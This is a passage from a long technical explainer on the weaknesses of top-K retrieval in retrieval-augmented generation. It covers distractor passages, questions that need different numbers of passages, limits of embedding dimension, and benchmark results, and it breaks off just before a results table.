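# Why top-K retrieval fails to ground language models: irrelevant passages, missing knowledge and truncated context

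## What does top-K retrieval do, and what does it take for granted?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds text related to a question in an outside store, the system adds that text to the question, and a language model writes its answer from both. The usual search rule, top-K retrieval, ranks all stored items by their similarity to the question and passes on the K highest, where K is a number the developer fixes in advance. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), which proposes a replacement, describes top-K as the rule most RAG systems adopt.

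Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses a limitation of language models. A model stores the facts it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This parametric knowledge stops growing when training ends, and it never included private material. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of missing knowledge. Further training could add such facts, but it requires access to the parameters, which closed models do not allow, and it can damage abilities the model already had. RAG changes only what the model reads. The system searches a store called the knowledge base. The retriever scores and ranks the contents of that store, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer.

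### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into passages, which it stores and retrieves as single units. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each and put the article's title in front of each one. They found that fixed-length passages did better than natural paragraphs, both in retrieval and in the accuracy of the final answers. Commercial systems tend to measure passages in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default of 800 tokens per passage with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage normally appears whole in the next.

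An encoder, itself a neural network, then turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together. In the system of Karpukhin and colleagues the list has 768 numbers. One encoder handles passages and another handles questions. Training presents the two encoders with a question q, a passage p⁺ that answers it and several passages p⁻ that do not, and it minimises the loss

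L = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(s(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(s(q, p⁻)) ) ],

where s is the similarity score. The loss falls as the score of the right passage rises above the scores of the wrong ones. Adding the same amount to every score for a question leaves L unchanged, so this training teaches an order among passages and sets no absolute standard of relevance.

A passage's embedding does not depend on the question, so the system can embed all 21 million passages once, offline, and embed only the question when it arrives. This makes the method fast, but it also means that neither encoder ever processes a question and a passage together.

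Next comes the scoring. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, give cosine similarity as the common choice:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖).

The numerator is the inner product of the two vectors, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. With embeddings of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0 for the same question. Karpukhin and colleagues used the plain inner product, which equals the cosine when every embedding has length 1, and found that other similarity functions performed about as well.

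OpenAI illustrates the scoring by comparing the question "When did we go to the moon?" with three stored sentences. One dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 and has 0% keyword overlap with the question but 65% cosine similarity. Another names Neil Armstrong as the first person to walk on the moon and has 27% overlap and 43% similarity. The third, about eating a tasty moon cake, has 40% overlap but only 28% similarity.

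Keyword matching would rank the moon cake sentence first, but embeddings rank the right sentence first even though it shares no words with the question. The system then sorts the sentences by score and keeps the first K. With K = 1, the generator would receive only the sentence with the landing date. With K = 2, it would also receive the Neil Armstrong sentence, and with K = 3 the moon cake sentence too, because the system selects by rank, however low the score. The moon cake sentence would then be a distractor, a retrieved passage that does not help answer the question and may mislead the generator.

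Many systems then reorder the retriever's first results with a reranker, a slower but more accurate model. The reranker can process the question together with each candidate because it has perhaps a hundred candidates to score instead of millions. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the first stage is meant to find every relevant passage, and the reranker is meant to let few irrelevant ones through.

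Finally, the system pastes the surviving passages into the prompt along with the question. The prompt has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Tang and colleagues call pasting the default way of combining retrieved text with a model, since it works with any model that accepts a longer prompt. The generator then answers from the pasted text and its parametric knowledge. The procedure doesn't determine which of the two prevails when they disagree.

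### Recall and precision at K

Two measures describe how good a set of K items is. Suppose the knowledge base holds R items relevant to a question and r of them are among the K retrieved. Then

recall at K = r / R,  precision at K = r / K.

If four passages in the store are relevant and a search with K = 10 returns three of them, recall is 75% and precision is 30%. Raising K to 20 cannot lower recall. If the longer list includes the fourth relevant passage, recall rises to 100%, but precision drops to 20%.

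Measuring recall in this strict sense requires someone to identify every relevant passage, which is impractical for a store the size of Wikipedia. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore report top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the k passages contains the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, their retriever reached 78.4% at k = 20 and 85.4% at k = 100, compared with 59.1% and 73.7% for BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. Top-k accuracy is more lenient than recall because a single hit counts as full success. That is fair when a question has a one-line answer, but too generous when the answer has to draw on five passages.

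### The same procedure on a knowledge graph

A knowledge base can also be a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen). *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) applies top-K retrieval to such graphs with almost no change. For the question "Who is the author of Lady Susan?", its system, KAPING, finds the entity Lady Susan in the graph and collects every triple attached to it. It then writes each triple out as text, embeds the triples and the question with an off-the-shelf model, and keeps the ten triples most similar to the question.

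The only important difference from document search is that the method narrows the candidates by entity before ranking them. This can still leave many triples to rank. In WebQuestionsSP, one of the question sets that Baek and colleagues used, 27% of the questions concern entities with more than 1,000 triples. The ten chosen triples go above the question, one per line, under a heading that always describes them as facts "meaningful to answer the question", whether or not they are.

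### Where the design comes from

The fixed K is older than RAG. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) presented DrQA, which searched Wikipedia and then used a second model to look for the answer in the results. The paper tested the search step by checking whether the answer appeared in at least one of the top five pages.

The name and the basic design of RAG come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues to a generator called BART, with about 400 million parameters. Their model treats the passage that holds the answer as an unknown and averages over the candidates. In its simpler version, RAG-Sequence, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

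p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top K passages z.

The term p(z | x) comes from the similarity score, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator assigns to the answer after reading passage z. In principle the sum runs over all 21 million passages, but summing over only the top K makes the computation practical. Lewis and colleagues trained with K = 5 or 10 and saw no significant difference between the two. They chose K for testing using held-out questions. For question answering, they reported results with 50 passages for RAG-Sequence and 15 for RAG-Token, which can use a different passage for each token of the answer. They used ten on two other tasks.

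In this arrangement, BART read each passage separately, and the sum weighted each result by the passage's score, so a poor match had little effect on the answer. A larger K meant more readings, but not longer ones. Today's default is to put all K passages into a single prompt. The scores are then used only to rank the passages, and the prompt presents the tenth passage the same way as the first, apart from its position.

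Lewis and colleagues also considered searches that find nothing useful. They tried adding an empty "null document" to the K real ones, so that the model could put its weight on that instead of a passage, and tested three ways of learning its score. None improved performance, so they left the option out for simplicity. On one task, where Wikipedia often lacked the answer, the model learned to fetch the same set of documents for questions that retrieval was unlikely to help, which suggested to them that a null document might be unnecessary. This behavior depended on training the retriever and generator together, which a system built from off-the-shelf parts does not do.

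Top-K retrieval is appealing because replacing the knowledge base can update a model's answers without retraining. One test covered 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia as its knowledge base, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the knowledge base and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or less.

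### Why a fixed number, and which number

Taguchi and colleagues argue against a fixed K but grant that it is "simple and modular". It needs no training of its own and works with any retriever and any generator. Tang and colleagues rate running each stage once in a set order as the cheapest and most predictable way to organise a RAG system. K times the maximum passage length gives a ceiling on the retrieved tokens, so a developer can work out the cost of a question in advance. Answers also take longer as K grows. With the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model, Baek and colleagues measured answer times of 1.89 times the baseline with ten retrieved facts and 3.77 times with thirty.

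Commercial services return few results by default. OpenAI returns at most 10 unless the developer asks for more, up to a limit of 50. Amazon's Bedrock service returns up to five, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*. OpenAI notes in its instructions for file search that asking for fewer results saves tokens and time but may make the answers worse.

These figures do not all count the same thing, because a system with a reranker has more than one K. Anthropic's standard recipe merges the results of keyword search and embedding search, then adds "the top-K chunks" to the prompt. In the extended version that Together AI describes, the retriever fetches 150 passages and a reranker selects 20 of them for the generator. Bedrock has a separate setting for each step. AWS lets developers fetch from 1 to 100 passages, and its *BedrockRerankingConfiguration*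 page documents another setting for how many to return after reranking. The number fetched limits recall, because a reranker can only choose from the passages the retriever found.

Even fewer passages can reach the prompt. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* page describes an older tool, which the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026. With the GPT-4 models, it passed on up to 20 passages, totaling at most 16,000 tokens. Twenty passages of the default size, 800 tokens, reach that limit exactly. But developers could raise the passage size to 4,096 tokens, and then only three full passages fit, whatever K they had asked for.

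### Three assumptions

Top-K retrieval gives the generator what it needs when three conditions hold, and the procedure checks none of them.

Top-K retrieval assumes that every question needs about K items. The developer picks K before seeing any question, so the system retrieves as many items for a question about a single date as for one that asks for a complete list.

Top-K retrieval assumes that the knowledge base holds the answer. It selects the highest-ranked items, so a store with at least K items returns K of them even when none is relevant to the question, and they appear in the same format as good evidence would. Some services let developers set a minimum score so that a search can return nothing, but in OpenAI's older tool the default minimum was 0.

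Top-K retrieval assumes that the retrieved passages fit in the prompt and that the generator uses them. If the K passages exceed the context window, or a tighter budget such as the 16,000 tokens above, the system drops some of the text. Even when they all fit, the generator has to find the useful passage, wherever it is in the prompt, and base its answer on it.

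## Why can no single K suit every question?

Some questions need one passage, some need dozens, and some have no answer in the knowledge base. Suppose a retriever ranks ten passages for each of three questions.

| Question | Relevant passages | Similarity scores, rank 1 to rank 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (rank 1) | 0.82, 0.61, 0.60, 0.58, 0.57, 0.55, 0.54, 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 |
| B | 8 (ranks 1 to 8) | 0.79, 0.78, 0.77, 0.75, 0.74, 0.73, 0.71, 0.70, 0.56, 0.55 |
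| C | 0 | 0.63, 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57, 0.56, 0.55, 0.54 |

The ranking is perfect, in that every relevant passage scores higher than every irrelevant one. Recall and precision come out as follows.

| Question | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | recall 100%, precision 100% | recall 100%, precision 20% | recall 100%, precision 12.5% |
| B | recall 12.5%, precision 100% | recall 62.5%, precision 100% | recall 100%, precision 100% |
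| C | recall undefined, precision 0% | recall undefined, precision 0% | recall undefined, precision 0% |

Suppose question A has one relevant passage, B has eight and C has none, and the retriever ranks every relevant passage above the irrelevant ones. K = 1 is right for A but misses seven of the passages relevant to B. Raising K to 8 retrieves all of B's passages but adds seven distractors to A's one. A compromise of K = 5 is wrong for all three questions, because it adds four distractors for A, misses three relevant passages for B and returns five useless passages for C, which needs K = 0. A better retriever would not help, since the ranking is already correct.

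Top-K retrieval ignores the gaps between scores. Here, any cut-off between 0.63 and 0.70 would separate relevant from irrelevant passages for all three questions, and Taguchi and colleagues base their replacement for top-K on gaps of this kind. Real scores seldom allow one cut-off for every question, because training sets no absolute standard of relevance. A score of 0.65 can mean a good match for one question and a poor one for another.

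The number of passages a question needs also varies within real datasets. Each question in MuSiQue chains together two to four simpler ones and needs one gold passage per step. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) reports that 14,376 of MuSiQue's training questions need two passages, 4,387 need three and 1,175 need four. With K = 5, even a perfect ranking would give the generator three distractors for every two-passage question, and these questions make up 72% of the training set.

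### When the relevant text outgrows the budget

MuSiQue's range of two to four is narrow. Some questions, such as "Which colleges in California have over 10,000 students?", need every matching entry, however many there are. Taguchi and colleagues tested retrieval on 90 such questions from the HoloBench benchmark, in which experimenters can set how much of the text is relevant. Each question came with about 100,000 tokens of text in passages of roughly 40 tokens. The team fixed the retrieval budget in tokens, which amounts to fixing K because the passages are of similar length. A budget of 5,000 tokens holds about 125 passages. The table gives the share of the relevant passages that the retriever found.

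| Retrieval budget | 5,000 relevant tokens | 10,000 relevant tokens | 25,000 relevant tokens | 50,000 relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 12% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 5,000 tokens | 52% | 32% | 14% | 8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 67% | 59% | 29% | 15% |
| 25,000 tokens | 78% | 78% | 68% | 40% |
| 50,000 tokens | 87% | 87% | 87% | 77% |

With a 5,000-token budget, recall falls from 52% to 8% as the relevant material grows tenfold, from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. Most of that fall is due to the budget, since 5,000 tokens can hold at most a tenth of 50,000, however good the ranking. The retriever found a larger share of what the budget allowed as relevant text became more common, rising from roughly 52% to 75%. At 50,000 relevant tokens, about three quarters of the text it returned was relevant, but it still missed 92% of the evidence.

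A large token budget finds more of the relevant text but also adds more irrelevant text. When only 5,000 tokens are relevant, retrieving 50,000 gives 87% recall, but at least nine tenths of the prompt is irrelevant.

The best budget for the final answers also grew with the amount of relevant text. With GPT-4o as the generator and another model grading its answers, the best of the five budgets was 10,000 tokens when 5,000 tokens were relevant (a score of 49.8 out of 100) and 50,000 tokens when 50,000 were relevant (34.6). Swapping the two budgets would have lowered the scores to 43.8 and 23.2 respectively. The overall shift is clear, although with 90 questions the differences between neighbouring budgets are too small to trust.

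On TriviaQA, where the questions have short factual answers, GPT-4o got 96 of 100 right with 1,000 tokens of retrieved text and 93 with 50,000. The three-question difference could be chance, but accuracy did not improve with fifty times as much text.

A developer who knew the type of question in advance could choose a budget to suit it, but Taguchi and colleagues could identify the best of the five budgets only after running them all.

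### Several copies of one fact

K sets the number of passages retrieved, but some of those passages may repeat the same information. Top-K retrieval scores each passage against the question without comparing the passages with each other, so if the knowledge base contains the same fact several times, the copies get nearly the same score and rank next to each other.

A fixed K is most harmful when a question takes several steps to answer. Suppose someone asks where the author of *Lady Susan* was born. Three near-identical passages state that Jane Austen wrote *Lady Susan*, and they score 0.84, 0.83 and 0.83. A fourth passage gives Austen's birthplace but doesn't mention the novel, and it scores 0.71. With K = 3, the generator receives the three passages that name Austen but not the one that gives her birthplace. Precision and recall barely reflect this failure. Precision is 100% because all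 three retrieved passages are relevant, and recall is 75% because only one of the four relevant passages is missing.

*Finding the Right Balance* (2026) measured how answers changed as near-duplicates entered the pool of candidate passages for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of multi-step questions. Plain nearest-neighbour retrieval collapsed once only about one in a thousand pairs of passages were near-duplicates. In a pool of 100 passages, which contains 4,950 pairs, that would be about five near-duplicate pairs.

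Maximal marginal relevance, a standard remedy from 1998, picks passages one at a time and marks down any candidate that resembles those already picked. Researchers have disagreed about whether such methods help, and *Finding the Right Balance* traces much of the disagreement to the candidate pools they used. Diversifying helps mainly when the pool is redundant, for instance when the passages come from one long document or when repeated searches fetch overlapping text. Many working systems probably have redundant pools, because they split documents into overlapping passages, as OpenAI does by default.

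### Can a larger K make up for a poor ranking?

In the *Lady Susan* example, K = 4 would have fixed the problem. Retrieving more passages than a question needs helps protect against ranking mistakes. Iratni and colleagues tested the alternative by matching K to each MuSiQue question, so that a two-step question got two passages and a four-step question got four. With a small off-the-shelf embedding model as the retriever, 12.8% of answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 14.1% when every question got five passages. The shorter lists had fewer distractors, but they also left out gold passages that the retriever had ranked too low.

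The K that a question needs is the rank of the lowest-ranked passage its answer requires. This rank depends on the question and the retriever, not only on the number of relevant passages.

A modest increase in K will recover missed relevant passages if they tend to rank just below the cut-off, but not if they can rank anywhere. Researchers have also studied theoretically whether embeddings can, in principle, rank the right passages at the top.

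Suppose a knowledge base holds n documents, each embedded as a list of d numbers, and that all vectors have length 1. Pick any k of the documents and call them S. A question vector retrieves S with margin γ if every document in S scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved in the version of March 2026 that if every possible set of k documents has such a question vector, then

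C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents among n.

The proof is short. Take two different sets S and T, with question vectors u and w. Choose a document a that is in S but not in T, and a document b that is in T but not in S. Since u ranks a above b by at least 2γ, and w ranks b above a by at least 2γ, adding the two inequalities gives

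(u − w) · (a − b) ≥ 4γ.

Since a and b have length 1, a − b has length at most 2. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so u − w must have length at least 2γ. Any two question vectors are therefore at least 2γ apart, and balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the big ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones. There is one small ball for each of the C(n, k) sets, which gives the bound.

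Weller and colleagues set γ = 0.1, which they describe as roughly standard for models in use. The denominator is then log 11, or about 2.398. For a million documents and k = 10, log C(n, k) is about 123.05, so the bound is 52 dimensions. For k = 1,000, log C(n, k) is about 7,903, so the bound is 3,296 dimensions. They say most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have around 4,096.

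### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out very little for the values of K that RAG systems use. For k = 10, the bound requires 52 dimensions, and Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever has 768, almost fifteen times as many.

The theorem also makes a very demanding assumption, that some question retrieves each possible set of documents. A million documents contain about 2.8 × 10^53 different sets of ten. Nobody would ask for almost any of these, such as a set with a recipe, a court ruling and eight football reports. Weller and colleagues reply that users increasingly combine unrelated conditions, and they cite the test question "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". With enough "and" and "or", a user can pick out nearly any set. That is a fair point about where search is heading, but the questions users ask would still fall well short of covering every set. Weller and colleagues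 also acknowledge that the theorem does not identify in advance which combinations will fail, and that it does not cover a retriever that may get a few of them wrong.

The figure for k = 1,000 is flawed for a different reason. It assumes a score gap that no number of dimensions can produce. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, worked out the largest gap that vectors of length 1 can guarantee for every set of k documents. In a large collection it approaches 1/√k, which is about 0.032 for k = 1,000. But γ = 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2, which is possible only up to about k = 25. The bound of 3,296 dimensions is therefore only vacuously true. Putting the largest achievable margin into the same formula gives about 1,900 dimensions instead. That is still more than most deployed systems have, so the number of dimensions does limit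 retrieval for questions with a thousand relevant documents.

Wang and colleagues found that if relevant documents don't have to outscore the rest by a minimum margin, the number of dimensions needed is proportional to k and does not depend on the size of the collection. A construction from 1985 needs only 2k + 1 dimensions, or 21 for k = 10. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the margin that this construction guarantees. For a million documents and k = 10, the formula gives less than 10^−126, so the construction would be useless in practice because the slightest rounding of the vectors would scramble the ranking.

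Bangachev and colleagues then settled the case between these extremes. To retrieve every set of k documents with close to the best possible margin, an embedding needs on the order of k · log(n/k) dimensions, and that many are enough. The result leaves the constant factor open, so it doesn't give an exact number for a particular system. But for k = 10, going from a million documents to a trillion only slightly more than doubles the number of dimensions needed. They say this explains why embeddings with about a thousand dimensions work for enormous collections.

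### Vectors trained on the test itself

Training may not find good vectors even when they provably exist. To test what it can find, Weller and colleagues removed language from the problem. They gave every document and every question its own freely adjustable vector and trained these vectors directly on the correct answers. Each question had two relevant documents, and every possible pair of documents had a question. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until training could no longer get every question right.

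Ten dimensions were enough to represent all pairs of up to about 36 documents, 20 dimensions for about 120 and 45 dimensions for about 626. A cubic curve fits these points closely. Extended to the sizes of real embeddings, it predicts a limit of about 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings could not represent all pairs at web scale.

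That conclusion extrapolates a curve from 45 dimensions to 4,096, and it depends on the training loss. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, the same type of loss that Karpukhin and colleagues used for their retriever. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which scores each question–document pair separately, the vectors needed close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. Five is the theoretical minimum for retrieving pairs of documents. The cubic curve therefore describes what one training method achieves, which is far below the geometric limit. It is unclear whether the sigmoid loss would also help real text retrievers. Weller and colleagues note that text models almost never use it because it has performed worse for them.

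### A simple test that embeddings fail

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT to test the idea with real sentences. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Exactly two documents answer each question. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, paired in nearly every possible way. The table gives recall at three values of K.

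| Method | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 85.7% | 90.4% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 23.1% | 34.6% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever (single vector) | 3.0% | 6.8% | 18.9% |
| GritLM (single vector) | 2.4% | 4.1% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding (single vector) | 1.6% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (single vector) | 0.8% | 1.8% | 4.8% |

Here a larger K does not make up for poor ranking. The best single-vector model finds 3% of the relevant documents at K = 2 and only 19% at K = 100, where at least 98 of the documents it returns for each question are irrelevant. A model's general quality does not reliably predict its results here either. Qwen3 Embedding scored highest of these embedding models on BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests, but lowest in this table.

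Multi-vector search keeps one vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. To score a document, it finds the best match in the document for each token of the question and adds up the similarity scores. It can therefore match a single word such as "quilting", whereas a single vector has to blend dozens of hobbies into one point.

Keyword search does best on LIMIT because the question and the right documents share the exact word. Weller and colleagues tested this on a version with only the 46 relevant documents, replacing the items people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score dropped by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embedding's by 39%, which left BM25 behind most of the single-vector models. Having a model read the documents works better than either kind of search. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them in one prompt with the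 46 original documents.

### Room in the vectors, trouble in the training

Results from the same paper count against the idea that low LIMIT scores come from too few dimensions. When Weller and colleagues trained a model on the test questions, it reached 85.5% recall at K = 2 with 32 dimensions. When they trained it on similar questions about other hobbies, it reached only 2.8% at K = 10, even with 1,024 dimensions. The vectors had room for the answers, but the model lacked a general rule for placing a new question near the right documents.

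Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured this gap on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched for a vector for each question that would rank the relevant documents at the top. The results give a minimum for what the document vectors can support. They then compared these results with those from the vectors that trained question encoders produce. In both cases, they set K for each question to the exact number of relevant documents.

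On nearly every dataset, there was a question vector that would have retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, even when a small, older encoder with 768 dimensions produced the document vectors. The trained encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. The clear exception to the 95% result was a dataset on COVID research, where the typical question has 529 relevant documents and even the best possible question vector retrieved a smaller share. This fits the theory's prediction that geometry limits retrieval when k is large.

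Further training on each dataset did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching questions to documents takes reasoning, the larger of the two encoders reached 98% recall on the questions it had trained on and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT it reached 7% on new questions, while a multi-vector model with comparable training reached 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues note that a different training recipe might do better. They also prove that some tasks are inherently hard to learn, using an example they call contrived, in which changing one keyword changes the whole set of relevant documents. A small network could answer perfectly, but a learner that sees only aggregate statistics of its training data would need exponentially many of those statistics to beat chance. They do not claim that real searches resemble this task.

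On the ordinary benchmarks that Wikum and colleagues tested, the question encoder was usually the weaker part, but on some tasks the single-vector representation itself is the obstacle. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of questions and documents for which a single vector must be exponentially large to rank every relevant document first, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough. On their benchmark, ANDOR, further training substantially improved the multi-vector models but barely helped the single-vector ones.

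When Wikum and colleagues raised K from 10 to 100, recall improved on all three groups of datasets. But even with 100 documents, the single-vector encoders had lower recall than a well-placed question vector achieves with only as many documents as are relevant, which is two on LIMIT.

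## How much do irrelevant passages harm the answer?

Experiments show that irrelevant passages can make a generator's answers less accurate, so setting K high for every question risks more errors as well as adding time and expense. A single passage that is on topic but lacks the answer can lower a model's accuracy by more than ten points, even when the prompt also contains the gold passage. Passages on unrelated topics usually do less damage, although early studies disagreed sharply about how much.

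### Measuring distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give each irrelevant passage a score. They show a model one question and one passage that does not answer it, and tell the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p),

which is the probability that the model fails to abstain. A score of 0 means that the model is certain to decline, as it should. A score of 1 means that it is certain to answer anyway. The score is cheap to compute, because the model only has to process the prompt once and does not have to write anything.

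A passage can score high without misleading the model, because the model may have known the answer from training and given it despite the instruction. To check whether the score predicts wrong answers, Amiraz and colleagues put the gold passage and one distractor in the same prompt, using questions from Natural Questions. They called a distractor weak if its score was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. They tested the passages in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

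| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Loss from the hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
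| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered every model's score by roughly 6 to 11 points, while a weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Within each family, larger models lost fewer points, but even the 70-billion-parameter model lost 5.9 points to one hard distractor.

One test question asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the gold passage names that film. For the distractor, Amiraz and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write a passage about a supposed popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage states that the belief is wrong. With both passages in its prompt, Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly when the distractor was instead a passage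 about other Willie Nelson songs in films.

The misleading passage has a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. The same passages tend to be the most distracting across models, but the strength of their effect varies. Amiraz and colleagues appear to have sorted passages separately for each model, since they call the misleading passage hard only for the 3-billion-parameter models. If so, the table shows how much harm a hard distractor does when one is retrieved. Fewer passages may also be hard distractors for larger models.

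### Why better search finds more misleading passages

Most distractors in a working system come from the retriever. Amiraz and colleagues searched Wikipedia and scored how distracting the irrelevant results were. The average distracting effect was highest for the top-ranked results and fell steadily further down the ranking.

The likely reason is that the retriever and the generator make similar mistakes. An irrelevant passage ranks high because it resembles one that would answer the question, for example by containing the same names and the same kind of fact. This resemblance also makes the generator more likely to take an answer from it. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the color of Napoleon's horse. A passage about the color of his first wife's horse matches almost everything in the question but gives the wrong color.

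Reranking tends to leave more distracting irrelevant passages near the top, because these passages have scored well with both the retriever and the more demanding reranker. Amiraz and colleagues found that a reranker consistently raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five positions. That average leaves out the relevant passages that the reranker moves up, so the result does not mean that reranking harms answers overall.

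In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested how irrelevant passages affect a model's answers. They gave three models one passage containing the answer and a growing number of irrelevant ones. The irrelevant passages came from e5, which is a strong embedding retriever, from two weaker retrievers, including BM25, or from a random draw. Accuracy generally fell as irrelevant passages were added, and the models struggled more with those from e5 than with those from BM25 or the random draw. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large commercial model, coped well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. Since the number of passages was the same in each comparison, the difference must come mainly from their content.

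Precision does not measure how much each irrelevant passage harms the answer, because it counts them all equally. In tests by Jin and colleagues, e5 had higher precision than BM25, yet accuracy dropped more with e5 as K increased.

### Accuracy rises with K, then falls

In a real search, raising K adds gold passages as well as distractors. Jin and colleagues measured the net effect by increasing K for four models on Natural Questions. With the e5 retriever, accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply or levelled off, while with BM25 it mostly kept rising or fell slightly. The results were similar on PopQA, a set of questions about less famous people and things.

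The retrievers' recall helps explain the difference. With 40 passages, e5 found relevant text for 90% of questions and BM25 for 73%. A strong retriever tends to rank the gold passage near the top, so a larger K soon adds little except distractors, which are more misleading than a weak retriever's. With a weak retriever, a larger K can still add gold passages that were ranked lower. Accuracy also stayed below recall at every K that Jin and colleagues tested with Gemma-2-9B, so the model sometimes got the question wrong even with the answer in its prompt.

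These curves mix two causes, because adding passages also lengthens the prompt, and length can do harm by itself. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *More Documents, Same Length*. They used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, each with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs that include the gold passages and distractors on related topics. They removed distractors in stages, from 20 paragraphs to 15, 10, 8 and finally only the gold passages. At each stage they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighboring text from the same Wikipedia articles, which kept the total length the same and the evidence in about the same place.

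Fewer documents gave better answers in most cases. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 improved by 5% to 10% on average with fewer documents, though their smaller versions improved less. Qwen2 scored about the same with any number of documents, and slightly higher with 8 or 10.

Levy and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate problem from handling a long text. But cutting the number of documents probably also made the irrelevant text less misleading, which would be a simpler explanation of their results. The paragraphs they removed had been chosen for their similarity to the question, whereas the text they added was simply next to a chosen paragraph. Either way, the experiment shows that length alone does not explain the performance losses of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

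### Are unrelated passages harmless?

An early study, *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023), found large drops in score even from passages on unrelated topics. It tested Llama-2-13B on five sets of questions. The model answered with no passage, with the top Google result, or with a random passage (the top result for a different question). For questions that take several steps, it received a passage at each step. The scores below are out of 100, though the sets use different scoring rules.

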